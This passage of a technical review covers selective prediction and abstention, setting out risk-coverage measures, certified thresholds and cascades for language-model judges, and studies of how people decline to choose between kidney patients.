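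The experiments mostly used photographs. Rabanser's thesis gives results for three networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Each entry below gives the excess AURC, followed by the expected calibration error in brackets. The expected calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy after grouping predictions by confidence. Lower is better for both measures.

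| Method | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 0.086 (0.142) | 0.033 (0.052) | 0.031 (0.066) |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 (0.008) | 0.033 (0.045) | 0.032 (0.050) |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 (0.116) | 0.028 (0.034) | 0.028 (0.046) |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 (0.019) | 0.026 (0.026) | 0.026 (0.030) |

Temperature scaling removed almost all of the small network's calibration error but left its excess AURC nearly unchanged. Ensembles did best on all three networks. Self-adaptive training, which revises uncertain labels during training, helped a little. Some of these gains may come from higher accuracy, because excess AURC doesn't fully correct for accuracy.

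That problem affects the results on language models too. Rabanser and Papernot tested two sizes of Gemma 3, a Google model, on multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the first answer token as the score. On MMLU, a broad exam, the smaller model had an accuracy of 59.6% and an excess AURC of 0.107, while the larger had 74.5% and 0.082. A random ordering at accuracy $a$ has an excess AURC of $-a\ln a$, which is 0.308 for the smaller model and 0.219 for the larger. As a fraction of these random values, excess AURC went from 0.35 to 0.37, so the larger model was no better at ordering its answers.

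The smaller model's excess AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of MMLU and 0.316 on the noisiest. The low figure could reflect a low error rate. The high figure is close to 0.368, the most a random ordering can reach at any accuracy, so the score carried little information within the noisiest quarter. If preference models behave similarly, their scores may separate divided cases from easy ones but be of little use for choosing among the divided cases.

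Developers can check for ranking error by training a second model, on separate labelled cases, to predict when the first will be wrong. If the second model predicts errors better than the first model's own confidence does, a better ranking is possible. On CIFAR-100, such a predictor gained a clear advantage over ordinary and temperature-scaled confidence during training, but almost none over the ensemble.

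### Training a model to abstain

All of these methods except self-adaptive training add abstention after the model has learned to answer every case. A designer can instead include abstention in training, so that the model doesn't have to fit cases it will later skip. *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks* (2022) describes an early example, SelectiveNet, which adds a second output that determines whether the model answers and trains both outputs for a chosen coverage.

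Two recent methods train language models for selective prediction. *SelectLLM* (2026) builds it into fine-tuning, and reports better abstention than standard baselines on three question-answering datasets while keeping accuracy high. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* uses reinforcement learning with the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) as the training objective, so the model earns more reward for giving its errors low confidence. It reports better risk-coverage curves than several baselines, including on tasks outside the training domain.

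Neither result shows that the method would work on preferences. Because AURC gives confident errors extra weight, a single dissenting label on a 95–5 pair can have a large effect on training. Putting the least divided pairs first is still the best ordering on average, but the training signal would be noisy. Collecting several labels per pair would reduce the noise.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends comparing risk at equal coverage when one model is trained to abstain and the other uses a threshold, because the usual measures for trained abstention describe one policy at its own coverage.

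The model in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) classifies a case as "yes", "no" or "to be decided", and learns this third class, abstention, from labelled examples. On 44,597 test cases, its macro F1 was 0.825. F1 combines the share of a class's predictions that are right with the share of its true cases that the model finds, and macro F1 averages this over the three classes.

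This score covers every test case and counts a correct "to be decided" as a success, so it isn't comparable with the score of a model that abstains below a confidence threshold. A threshold leaves out the least confident cases, which would raise the score of almost any model whose confidence is informative. Chandrasekaran treats the value of the learned class and the effect of a threshold as separate questions. A fairer test would count "to be decided" as an abstention, find the share of cases that still get a "yes" or "no", and compare the model's accuracy with that of a two-class model whose threshold gives the same coverage.

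The two causes of doubt also arise with a learned class. A model can predict "to be decided" with 95% probability, which means it has learned to recognise that kind of case. It can also give the three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, which means it has no clear prediction. Chandrasekaran's rule gives "to be decided" in both cases if no class reaches its threshold in the second. The system should record the probabilities as well as the outcome, so that a reviewer can tell a recognised hard case from a failed prediction.

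## Guaranteeing a chosen level of agreement

If confidence scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.90 gives at least 90% agreement. Many scores aren't calibrated, and recalibrating them guarantees nothing about new cases. A designer can instead use the scores only to rank the cases, and use labelled cases to find how far down the ranking the model can answer while still meeting the target agreement. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this for language models used as judges to predict which of two texts people would prefer. The method gives guarantees such as "with probability at least 90%, the judge agrees with people on at least 90% of the cases it answers".

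The two probabilities in that statement are chosen separately. The risk level $\alpha$ is the largest acceptable selective risk, here 0.1. The error level $\delta$, also 0.1 here, is the largest acceptable probability that the calibration set leads to a threshold whose true risk is above $\alpha$.

### Finding the threshold

Suppose the judge answers $n$ calibration cases at some threshold and makes $k$ errors. If the cases are independent draws and the true risk is $R$, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. The upper bound on the risk is the largest $R$ that would still produce so few errors with probability at least $\delta$:

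$$\hat R^+ = \sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\}.$$

With no errors, $P(\text{Bin}(n,R) = 0) = (1-R)^n$, so the bound is $1 - \delta^{1/n}$. Certifying 90% agreement at $\delta = 0.1$ then requires $0.9^n \le 0.1$, or at least 22 answers. Each error raises the number of answers needed.

| Errors | Answered cases needed | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 0% |
| 1 | 38 | 2.6% |
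| 2 | 52 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 65 | 4.6% |
| 5 | 91 | 5.5% |

With 300 answered cases, the judge can make up to 22 errors (7.3%).

Fixed-sequence testing uses this bound to choose a threshold:

1. Before looking at the labels, choose $\alpha$, $\delta$ and a list of thresholds from strictest to loosest.
2. At the strictest threshold, count the answers and errors and calculate the bound.
3. If the bound is at most $\alpha$, move to the next threshold and repeat.
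4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, abstain on every case.

Testing thresholds in a fixed order protects against lucky results. If a designer tested 100 thresholds and picked the loosest one that passed, an unsafe threshold would have many chances to pass by luck. With a fixed order, the procedure can end on an unsafe threshold only if the strictest unsafe one passes, which has probability at most $\delta$. The proof in *Trust or Escalate* omits this step, but the conclusion holds for any list fixed in advance. The usual alternative, a Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, it would require 66 answers without an error instead of 22.

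If the first threshold is too high, too few calibration cases may reach it for the test to pass. Jung and colleagues give 0.999 as an example. If only 15 calibration cases score that high, the bound is 14.2% even with no errors, and the judge abstains on everything, although a threshold of 0.95 might have passed easily. The first threshold must therefore leave at least 22 answers. More is better, because a judge with a true agreement of 95% has only a 32% chance of getting all 22 right, but a 70% chance of making at most five errors in 91 answers. Designers can use separate unlabelled cases to check how many answers a starting threshold is likely to leave.

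### Simulated Annotators

The bound works with any confidence score, but coverage depends on how well the score orders the cases. Jung and colleagues propose a score called Simulated Annotators. They show the judge a few comparisons together with one annotator's choices, ask it to predict that annotator's choice on the new case, and repeat this for $N$ annotators. The confidence score is the average probability of the winning option:

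$$\kappa(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} P(y \mid x, \text{examples from annotator } j).$$

They tested it with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, which compares chatbot answers, and TL;DR, which compares summaries of online posts. For each dataset, the table gives the expected calibration error (lower is better) and $\text{AUROC}_f$ (higher is better).

| Confidence score | AlpacaEval | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
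| Largest probability | 0.217, 0.642 | 0.196, 0.731 |
| Written confidence | 0.215, 0.550 | 0.194, 0.548 |
| Same method with random labels | 0.113, 0.705 | 0.079, 0.734 |
| Same method with majority labels | 0.106, 0.718 | 0.062, 0.755 |
| Simulated Annotators | 0.095, 0.723 | 0.039, 0.755 |

The improvement seems to come mostly from prompting the judge several times with different examples, and only partly from simulating real people. When Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' choices with random ones, GPT-4 kept about 85% of the reduction in calibration error on AlpacaEval and 75% on TL;DR.

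### From cheap judges to costly ones

A cascade starts with a cheap judge and passes each case on which that judge abstains to a more expensive one. Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5 and finally GPT-4. They set the first judge's threshold on the full calibration set, the second's on the cases where the first abstained, and the third's on the cases where both abstained. The cascade abstains if all three judges do.

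Each of the three judges gets an error level of $\delta/3$, so the probability that any of them has an unsafe threshold is at most $\delta$. The risk of the whole cascade is a weighted average of the judges' risks, so it is at most $\alpha$ if each judge's risk is. The smaller error level makes each test stricter. At $\delta = 0.1$, each judge now needs 33 answers without an error to certify 90% agreement.

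To test the guarantee, Jung and colleagues randomly split each dataset into calibration and test cases 1,000 times. A split succeeds if agreement on the answered test cases reaches the target. The datasets include ChatArena, which contains real conversations with chatbots, and Auto-J, a benchmark for judges that also has ties.

| Dataset and target | Method | Coverage | Splits that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
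| TL;DR, 90% | Cascade with the bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| | GPT-4, threshold set without the bound | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| | GPT-4, threshold of 0.90 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| ChatArena, 85% | Cascade with the bound | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| | GPT-4, threshold set without the bound | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| | GPT-4, threshold of 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Auto-J, 80% | Cascade with the bound | 42.6% | 90.2% |
| | GPT-4, threshold set without the bound | 42.9% | 56.5% |
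| | GPT-4, threshold of 0.80 | 72.0% | 2.4% |

GPT-4 reached only about 78% agreement on ChatArena and 63.2% on Auto-J when it answered every case. Without the bound, the threshold is the loosest one at which the observed error rate stays below $\alpha$, so the true rate is above $\alpha$ roughly half the time. The table compares a cascade with GPT-4 alone, so it doesn't show how much the bound reduces coverage.

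The success rates match the theory, but the average agreement rates are closer to the target than the method should allow, which is hard to explain. On ChatArena, the cascade has 63.2% coverage, so it answers about 316 of the 500 calibration cases. Even if a single judge answered them all, it would need about 88% agreement on those cases for the bound to certify 85%. Average agreement on the test cases should then also be near 88%, but Jung and colleagues report 85.8%. A larger calibration set would allow a smaller margin, but they give its size as 500.

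How much the cascade saves depends on what it is compared with. With five simulated annotators, it costs about 43% less than GPT-4 with five, but 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once. With one simulated annotator, it costs 34% less than a single GPT-4 call, and coverage is still 60.9%. At a target of 80% agreement, a cascade without GPT-4 answered 68.3% of cases at 12.6% of the cost of GPT-4 and met the target in 90.8% of splits.

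To check which cases the cascade skips, Jung and colleagues also asked three to five people to judge each of 600 ChatArena cases. On average, the majority option got 81.5% of the votes on skipped cases and 90.2% on answered ones. Skipped and answered cases hardly differed in the lengths of the two texts or the overlap in their wording. The cascade therefore skips cases that divide people more, so the highest agreement with people that any judge could reach is also higher on the answered cases.

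### Newer judges and conformal methods

In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tried Simulated Annotators on two newer judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, and three datasets. In all six combinations, it had a lower calibration error than the judge's largest probability but was worse at ranking wrong judgments below right ones. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, $\text{AUROC}_f$ fell from 0.704 to 0.600 for the larger judge. The replication is inexact because they used the share of simulated annotators who agreed instead of averaging their probabilities. With five annotators, that share can only be 60%, 80% or 100%, which produces many ties.

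Their own score averages the judge's probabilities over both orders of each pair, which offsets any tendency to favour the first text. This score had a higher $\text{AUROC}_f$ than Simulated Annotators in all six combinations and needs only two judge calls per pair.

Badshah and colleagues also argue that binomial bounds give up too much coverage. Their method belongs to conformal prediction, a family of methods that use the judge's performance on calibration cases to control its error rate on a new one. They choose the loosest threshold at which

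$$k \le \alpha n - 1.$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$, 10 answers without an error are enough, compared with 22 for the binomial bound. With 300 answers, the judge can make 29 errors, compared with 22 under the binomial bound. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the risk is meant to be at most $\alpha$ on average over calibration sets and can be higher for the one set a designer has.

| Judge at a 10% risk target | MT-Bench coverage | Chatbot Arena coverage | RewardBench coverage |
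|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 43.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 46.6% | 89.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 55.1% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 58.3% | 93.5% |

Average risk over 1,000 splits was between 9.7% and 9.9% in every combination. An average this close to the limit suggests that many individual splits exceeded 10%. On MT-Bench, the smallest judge's coverage was more than double the 10.2% obtained with an uncorrected threshold, but the two results used different confidence scores. With the same score, an uncorrected threshold could never give lower coverage, because the condition for setting it is looser. Badshah and colleagues did not run the binomial method on the same data, so the table doesn't show how much coverage their method gains over it.

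The theorem in *SCOPE* is also too strong. Suppose a judge is wrong on 11% of cases and its confidence is unrelated to its errors. Some calibration sets will meet the condition at $\alpha = 0.1$ by luck, and the judge will then answer new cases with an 11% error rate. It abstains on all other calibration sets, so the overall error rate among its answers is still 11%. The proof treats the calibration cases and the new case as interchangeable even after the calibration cases have determined the threshold. The binomial method avoids this problem because it guarantees only that such calibration sets are rare. The flaw may matter little when confidence is informative and the calibration set is large, as in these experiments, which used 1,000 calibration cases.

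*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) controls a different quantity, the share of all cases that a combination of judges answers wrongly. This share, called the generalised risk, never increases as the threshold rises, so the standard conformal proof applies. But the error rate among the answered cases can still be high. With a limit of 10% and a coverage of 20%, half the answers could be wrong.

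Conformal methods can also return a set of answers that should contain the right one. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) applies this to ratings from 1 to 5. When Llama-3.1-70B rated the coherence of summaries, the sets met the 90% target but contained three of the five ratings on average. When there are only two options, a set with more than one answer contains both, which amounts to abstaining.

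Choosing among more than two options is harder. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) checked whether agreement rises with confidence when a judge picks the best of 5, 10 or 20 texts. They compared pairs of thresholds and counted how often the stricter one had lower agreement. For GPT-OSS-120B on TL;DR, this happened in 11% of comparisons with 5 texts and 30% with 20, where 50% would mean that confidence carries no information. They say this breaks an assumption behind the guarantee in *Trust or Escalate*. However, fixed-sequence testing remains valid even if risk rises and falls across the thresholds, as long as the list of thresholds is fixed in advance. The more likely harm is that the procedure stops too early and loses coverage.

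Their solution first makes a shortlist that contains people's favourite with probability at least $1-\alpha$, then picks one text from it or abstains. If the pick from the shortlist has a risk of at most $\varepsilon$, overall agreement is at least $(1-\alpha)(1-\varepsilon)$, or 81% when both are 0.1. This bound also requires that the shortlist misses the favourite no more often among answered cases than among all cases. For every judge and dataset in their table, at most 7% of comparisons on the shortlists were in the wrong order.

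The most recent cascade, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), uses much stronger models. It pairs JEV, a cheap service that returns only probabilities, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which decides every case that JEV leaves undecided, so the cascade never abstains. Li, Miao and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.90 on 96 labelled pairs and tested it on 1,610 others. JEV passed 31.5% of these to GPT-6. The cascade matched the benchmark labels on 93.4% of the pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, for 41% of GPT-6's fee. Because the aim was to stay within two percentage points of GPT-6's accuracy, and many of the labels concern mathematics, code or logic, the results provide little evidence about agreement with people's preferences.

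Choosing a threshold from a point estimate alone is risky. With about 100 labels, a threshold chosen without a confidence bound had about a 45% chance of losing more than two points, compared with about 5% for one chosen with a bound.

### What the guarantee assumes

The binomial bound requires independent cases, but the kidney survey's 8,092 labels are not independent because they come from only 289 participants. A designer could keep one randomly chosen label from each participant. If the model abstains on the five closest pairs, it answers about 237 of the 289 cases. To certify 85% agreement with a random person, it could then make at most 28 errors. The expected number under the fitted probabilities is about 26, which leaves a margin of only about two errors.

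Like any limit on selective risk, the guarantee applies to the average over the answered cases, not to each pair of patients. A risk of 10% could mean 5% on nine-tenths of the answers and 55% on the rest. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, the cascade with GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge used one threshold for two benchmarks. It was 0.82 points more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone on RewardBench and 4.81 points less accurate on the harder JudgeBench. Because RewardBench supplied 83% of the pairs, the combined loss was only about 0.1 points. The designers could set a threshold for each group of cases, but each group would then need enough calibration cases of its own.

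New cases also have to come from the same population as the calibration set. Suppose a model agrees with people on 95% of the easy cases it answers and 75% of the hard ones. Its overall agreement is 90% if a quarter of its answers are on hard cases, but 85% if half are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that researchers often build calibration sets to study a judge's errors, whereas test sets reflect ordinary use. The mix of cases is therefore likely to differ unless the designer draws the calibration cases from the same stream as the cases the model will decide.

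When a new model answers the same questions in a different style, the style can affect the judge's scores so that they no longer correspond to human labels in the same way. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls this transport failure. Li, Miao and colleagues found that, among pairs on which JEV's confidence was at least 0.90, its error rate was 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9% when the worse answer was. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that reusing one calibration set for several models can distort estimates of their accuracy, and distorts comparisons between them even more.

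Jung and colleagues tested a mild version of this shift by dividing ChatArena so that the calibration and test cases contained answers from entirely different models. The 85% agreement target was still met in 91.0% of splits, although coverage fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. This is encouraging, but all the models came from the same dataset, and the people whose preferences defined agreement did not change. The shift would be larger if a hospital used a kidney model calibrated on online volunteers to predict what its own patients or doctors prefer. The hospital would need labels from those people, and new ones if their views changed.

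Removing ties creates another mismatch. Badshah and colleagues left out every pair on which people had no preference, so their guarantee covers only pairs on which people picked a winner. When the model is in use, nobody knows beforehand which pairs those are. A model can therefore pass the calibration test and still confidently choose between two options when people have no preference.

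## Human indecision and machine abstention

A survey can let people say that they would rather not choose, instead of deleting the pairs on which they have no preference. The labels are then A, B and undecided. A model trained on these labels abstains when it can't tell which label people would give. A prediction of "undecided" is an answer rather than an abstention, and it is correct when people do decline to choose.

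The table gives four invented cases, each with the probability that a randomly drawn person would choose A, choose B or stay undecided. The three-label model answers if any of its probabilities reaches 0.70. The two-option model learned only from people who made a choice, so its probability for A is $P(A)/(P(A)+P(B))$. It uses the same threshold.

| Case | A | B | Undecided | Three-label model | Two-option model |
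|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Answers "A" | Answers "A" (0.95) |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | Answers "undecided" | Answers "A" (0.90) |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 | Abstains | Abstains (0.51) |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | Abstains | Answers "A" (0.90) |

In case 2, the model confidently predicts that people will be undecided. This counts towards coverage, as predicted ties did for the rankers that Ferrara and colleagues tested. In case 3, nearly everyone would choose an option, but the model can't predict which one. In case 4, the model can predict which option people would pick if they picked one, but not whether they would pick one.

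The two-option model is confident in cases 2 and 4, and its confidence is accurate for people who make a choice, but in case 2 only one person in ten would make one.

### What people do when they may flip a coin

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) measured how often people decline to choose between kidney patients. They showed two groups of online participants the same 15 pairs, describing each patient by age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children. One group of 62 people could answer "flip a coin", while the other group of 60 had to pick a patient. (An appendix gives the group sizes as 60 and 59, but the vote totals fit 62 and 60.) On every pair, the same patient got the most votes in both groups.

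| Group | Votes for the majority patient | Votes for the minority patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | not offered |

The people who could flip a coin made a choice in 655 of 930 answers, so their coverage was 70.4%. Of those choices, 88.7% went to the majority patient, compared with 83.4% in the group that had to choose. This resembles what happens when a model abstains. However, the two groups contained different people, which could explain part of the difference.

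A researcher could interpret the 275 coin flips in two simple ways. Discarding them assumes that undecided people would have voted like everyone else, so the majority patient's share should be 88.7% in both groups. Counting each flip as half a vote for each patient assumes that undecided people would have picked at random, so the share should be $(581 + 137.5)/930 = 77.3\%$. The actual share among people who had to choose was between these two values, and McElfresh and colleagues rejected both interpretations ($p < 0.01$).

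If the two groups were otherwise alike, and the people who chose would have made the same choices when forced, about 195 of the 275 coin flips (71%) would have become votes for the majority patient. Undecided people therefore seem to lean towards the majority patient, but less strongly than people who make a choice.

The statistical test treats all votes as independent, although each person cast 15. If correlation among each person's votes doubled the variance, the $p$-values would be about 0.04 for the first interpretation and 0.02 for the second, which is weaker evidence in the same direction.

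McElfresh and colleagues also conclude that people can be indecisive even when two options aren't nearly equal. The vote totals alone don't establish this, because someone who sees a slight difference between two patients might flip a coin when allowed but pick the slightly better patient when forced. In one such example from the paper, two patients are identical except that A has three drinks a week and B has four. Participants overwhelmingly chose A when forced to choose, but most preferred a coin flip when it was available. A model trained on the forced choices would learn to favour A with high confidence, and the researchers note that such data could be biased against people who drink more than average.

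Many people may prefer not to choose even when a large majority of forced choices agree. On one of the 15 pairs, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient, yet 35 of the 62 people who could flip a coin did so. On another, the forced choices split 43 to 17, but only 9 people flipped a coin. Across all 15 pairs, the correlation between the size of the forced majority and the number of coin flips is 0.00. (This uses 26 coin flips for the first pair, since the paper's table lists 2 but its totals require 26.) With so few pairs, the true correlation could be as high as 0.5 or as low as −0.5. Still, the result gives no reason to expect a model trained on forced choices to abstain where people are undecided.

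Systems that rate chatbots usually treat a draw as evidence that the two chatbots are equally good and move their ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that skipping the update after a draw improved predictions of later results, including draws, by 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the rating system. Draws were about 35% more likely on very easy or highly objective questions, but the gap between the two ratings made little difference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) instead found that ties were more common between closely matched chatbots, with a median tie rate of 21.1%, compared with 11.4% over all pairs. The two studies may define ties differently, since 30% to 40% of the comparisons in Tang and colleagues' data were draws. A tie can reflect the question as well as the two answers, so counting it as half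 a vote for each side is not a safe default.

### Why people decline to choose

McElfresh and colleagues drew on psychology, philosophy and economics to propose five possible rules for when a person is undecided. Each rule uses a threshold $\lambda$ and the person's utility $u$ for each patient, which measures how strongly they favour giving that patient a kidney. The last rule compares the patients one feature at a time, where $u_n$ is the utility from feature $n$ and $M_{AB} = \min_n\,(u_n(A) - u_n(B))$. The examples are invented.

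| Rule | The person is undecided when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Small difference | $\lvert u(A) - u(B)\rvert \le \lambda$ | The patients differ by one drink a week |
| Large difference | $\lvert u(A) - u(B)\rvert \ge \lambda$ | One patient is better on every feature by a wide margin |
| Both options poor | $\max(u(A), u(B)) \le \lambda$ | Both patients are old, heavy drinkers |
| Both options good | $\min(u(A), u(B)) \ge \lambda$ | Both patients are young parents |
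| No option dominant | $\max(M_{AB}, M_{BA}) \le \lambda$ | One patient is younger and the other has more children |

The large-difference rule seems odd, and the researchers included it for completeness. The other rules match familiar experiences, such as wanting to avoid the distress of rejecting a good option or being stuck because each option is better in some respect.

To allow for inconsistent answers, the models give each response a score $S$ and turn the scores into probabilities:

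$$P(r) = \frac{e^{S_r}}{e^{S_0} + e^{S_A} + e^{S_B}},$$

where $r$ is one of the three responses and 0 means undecided. Under the small-difference rule, $S_A = u(A) - u(B)$, $S_B = u(B) - u(A)$ and $S_0 = \lambda$. If $\lambda = 0.5$ and A's utility is 0.2 higher, the probabilities are 33% for A, 22% for B and 45% for a coin flip. If A's utility is 2 higher, the chance of a coin flip falls to 18%.

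The same models can describe people who have to choose. In the model, someone who would rather be undecided either draws again from their own probabilities until they get A or B, or picks one of the two at random. Let $q$ be the probability that they draw again. Discarding coin flips is equivalent to $q = 1$, and half-votes to $q = 0$. The vote totals from the 15 pairs give $q \approx 0.54$.

A second study tested the five rules on individuals. Each participant judged 40 random pairs, and the researchers fitted the models to 20 of the person's answers and tested them on the other 20. They excluded 26 people who never used the coin flip, which left 106. The probabilities in the table come from the median log-likelihood per answer and show roughly how much probability each model assigned to a typical person's actual answers.

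| Model | People for whom it fits best | Probability of training answers | Probability of test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 29 | 44% | 43% |
| Large difference | 11 | 44% | 41% |
| Both options poor | 8 | 44% | 41% |
| Both options good | 22 | 44% | 44% |
| No option dominant | 0 | 41% | 39% |
| Standard logit | 5 | 43% | 41% |
| Random answers | 1 | 33% | 33% |
| Neural network | 30 | 96% | 32% |

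No model was best for most people. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people have different reasons for being undecided. This is plausible, but 20 test answers per person are too few to identify each person's reason. The typical advantage of the both-good rule over the small-difference rule is a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 over 20 answers. The paper also gives two different score functions for the both-good rule, and only one matches the rule in the table, so it's unclear exactly which version was tested.

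The neural network overfitted badly, giving the training answers a probability of 96% but the test answers only 32%, slightly worse than guessing evenly among the three responses. It was nevertheless the best model for 30 people, so its performance varied widely. The problem seems to be a lack of data. A single network trained on answers from 100 people and tested on the whole population did better than every indecision model, with a test probability of 46% compared with 42% for the small-difference rule.

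Among people who had to choose, both difference rules fitted better than the standard logit model, and the researchers take this as a sign that indecision affects forced choices too. A simpler explanation may be that the logit model could not make equally strong predictions. The difference rules set the scores of A and B twice as far apart as the logit model does, and the fitting procedure limited how large the utilities could be. The two rules about poor and good options, which have the same spacing as the logit model, fitted no better than it did.

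McElfresh and colleagues suggest that some participants may have chosen a coin flip because they thought it was the fair way to allocate the kidney. A person who thinks so has decided how to allocate it without picking a patient, so their answer may not reflect indecision. A survey could separate these participants from undecided ones by offering "a coin flip would be fairest" and "I can't decide" as different answers.

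### Conflict and indifference

A single utility per patient can hide the difference between a choice that hardly matters and one that is agonising. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore keep a person's priorities separate, such as favouring younger patients or those with children. Let $\omega_j$ be the weight of priority $j$ and $\delta_j$ how strongly it favours A, with negative values favouring B. In the simplest version of the model, the evidence for A and for B is

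$$s^+ = \sum_j \omega_j \max(\delta_j, 0), \qquad s^- = \sum_j \omega_j \max(-\delta_j, 0).$$

The total evidence is $r = s^+ + s^-$ and the balance is $\kappa = s^+ - s^-$. A person is indifferent if $r < \tau_r$, because no priority gives much reason to prefer either option. They are in conflict if $r \ge \tau_r$ but $\lvert\kappa\rvert < \tau_\kappa r$, because strong reasons on both sides nearly cancel out. Otherwise they choose one of the options.

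Suppose a person gives equal weight to age and children, and both thresholds are 0.25.

| | Patient A much younger, patient B with more children | Patient A slightly younger, otherwise equal |
|---|---|---|
| Age favours A by | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Children favour B by | 0.7 | 0 |
| Evidence for A, for B | 0.40, 0.35 | 0.05, 0 |
| Total evidence $r$ | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Balance $\kappa$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| State | Conflict | Indifference |

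A Bradley-Terry model uses only the balance, so it makes the same prediction for both pairs. An indifferent person probably wouldn't mind which patient the model picked, but a conflicted person might mind a great deal.

Flanigan and Si looked for evidence that people experience conflict by reanalysing 20 interviews that Keswani and colleagues had conducted about kidney choices. One participant was comparing a patient who would live 10 more years and had a dependent with one who would live 20 more years and had none. The participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20 interviews, and 8 people showed them in at least two of their three choices. However, the signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common when people think aloud, even if they would have no trouble deciding.

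They then used simulations to test what happens when undecided people have to choose. Each simulated person had weights on five features, and the learner estimated these weights from the person's answers to questions comparing pairs of recipients, assuming that all answers followed a Bradley-Terry model. The loss in the table is the utility lost by choosing with the estimated weights instead of the true ones, as a share of the difference in utility between the best and worst choices.

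| How undecided people choose when forced | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.5% | 21% |
| By their most important priority that favours one option | 1.1% | 17% |
| The recipient most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, so forced choices may be good enough if the aim is reasonable choices in most cases. The estimated weights were less reliable, with errors between 14% and 24% of the maximum. For example, when people fell back on their most important priority, the learner exaggerated that priority's weight in 38 of 40 runs. These errors matter if officials want to use the weights to describe what someone values.

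Letting people report indecision helped considerably. Flanigan and Si compared three ways to learn the weights in one setting, with both thresholds at 0.4. They measured error as the sum of the absolute errors in the weights, which can be at most 2.

| Method | Error after 100 questions | Average loss after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly | 0.16 | 1.2% |
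| Indecision allowed, but undecided answers discarded | 0.34 | 1.8% |
| Indecision allowed and used for learning | 0.014 | 0.03% |

An undecided answer is informative because it limits the weights from both sides. Apart from noise, choosing A shows only that the balance $\kappa$ is above some value, while reporting conflict shows that it is close to zero. A single "undecided" response worked almost as well as separate responses for indifference and conflict. The advantage of undecided answers disappeared only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about nearly everything.

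These gains are probably larger than a real survey would achieve. The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, and the learner knew the form of the model that produced their answers. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might use the undecided option to avoid thinking, and that the benefits may be smaller when the learner can't choose which pairs to ask about. The simulated people also reported indifference exactly when $r$ was below $\tau_r$, so each answer revealed without error which side of the threshold they were on. Real people would sometimes be indifferent to a pair one day and have a slight preference the next. A fairer test would ask real participants a few dozen questions with an undecided option, then check how well the fitted model predicts new answers.

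### Scoring predictions with three labels

Suppose people decide 75 of 100 cases and are undecided on the other 25. The model returns "undecided" on 15 cases, and people are undecided on 5 of those. Both pick an option in 65 cases, and they pick the same one in 52 of them.

| | Model picks an option | Model returns "undecided" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pick an option | 65 (52 the same, 13 different) | 10 | 75 |
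| People are undecided | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The model's accuracy could be anywhere from 57% to 80%, depending on which cases count.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels among all cases | (52 + 5) / 100 | 57% |
| Matching picks among the model's picks | 52 / 85 | 61% |
| Matching picks among cases people decide | 52 / 75 | 69% |
| Matching picks where both decide | 52 / 65 | 80% |

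The model's selective accuracy is 57% or 61%, depending on what its "undecided" means. If it is a prediction that people would decline to choose, the model has answered all 100 cases and the figure is 57%. If it is an abstention, the model has answered 85 cases and the figure is 61%. The five matches then earn no credit, because an abstention predicts nothing about people's choices. Under both readings, picking an option when people are undecided counts as an error.

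The 80% figure measures only how often the model and people agree when both make a choice. It leaves out the 20 cases in which the model picked an option and people didn't.

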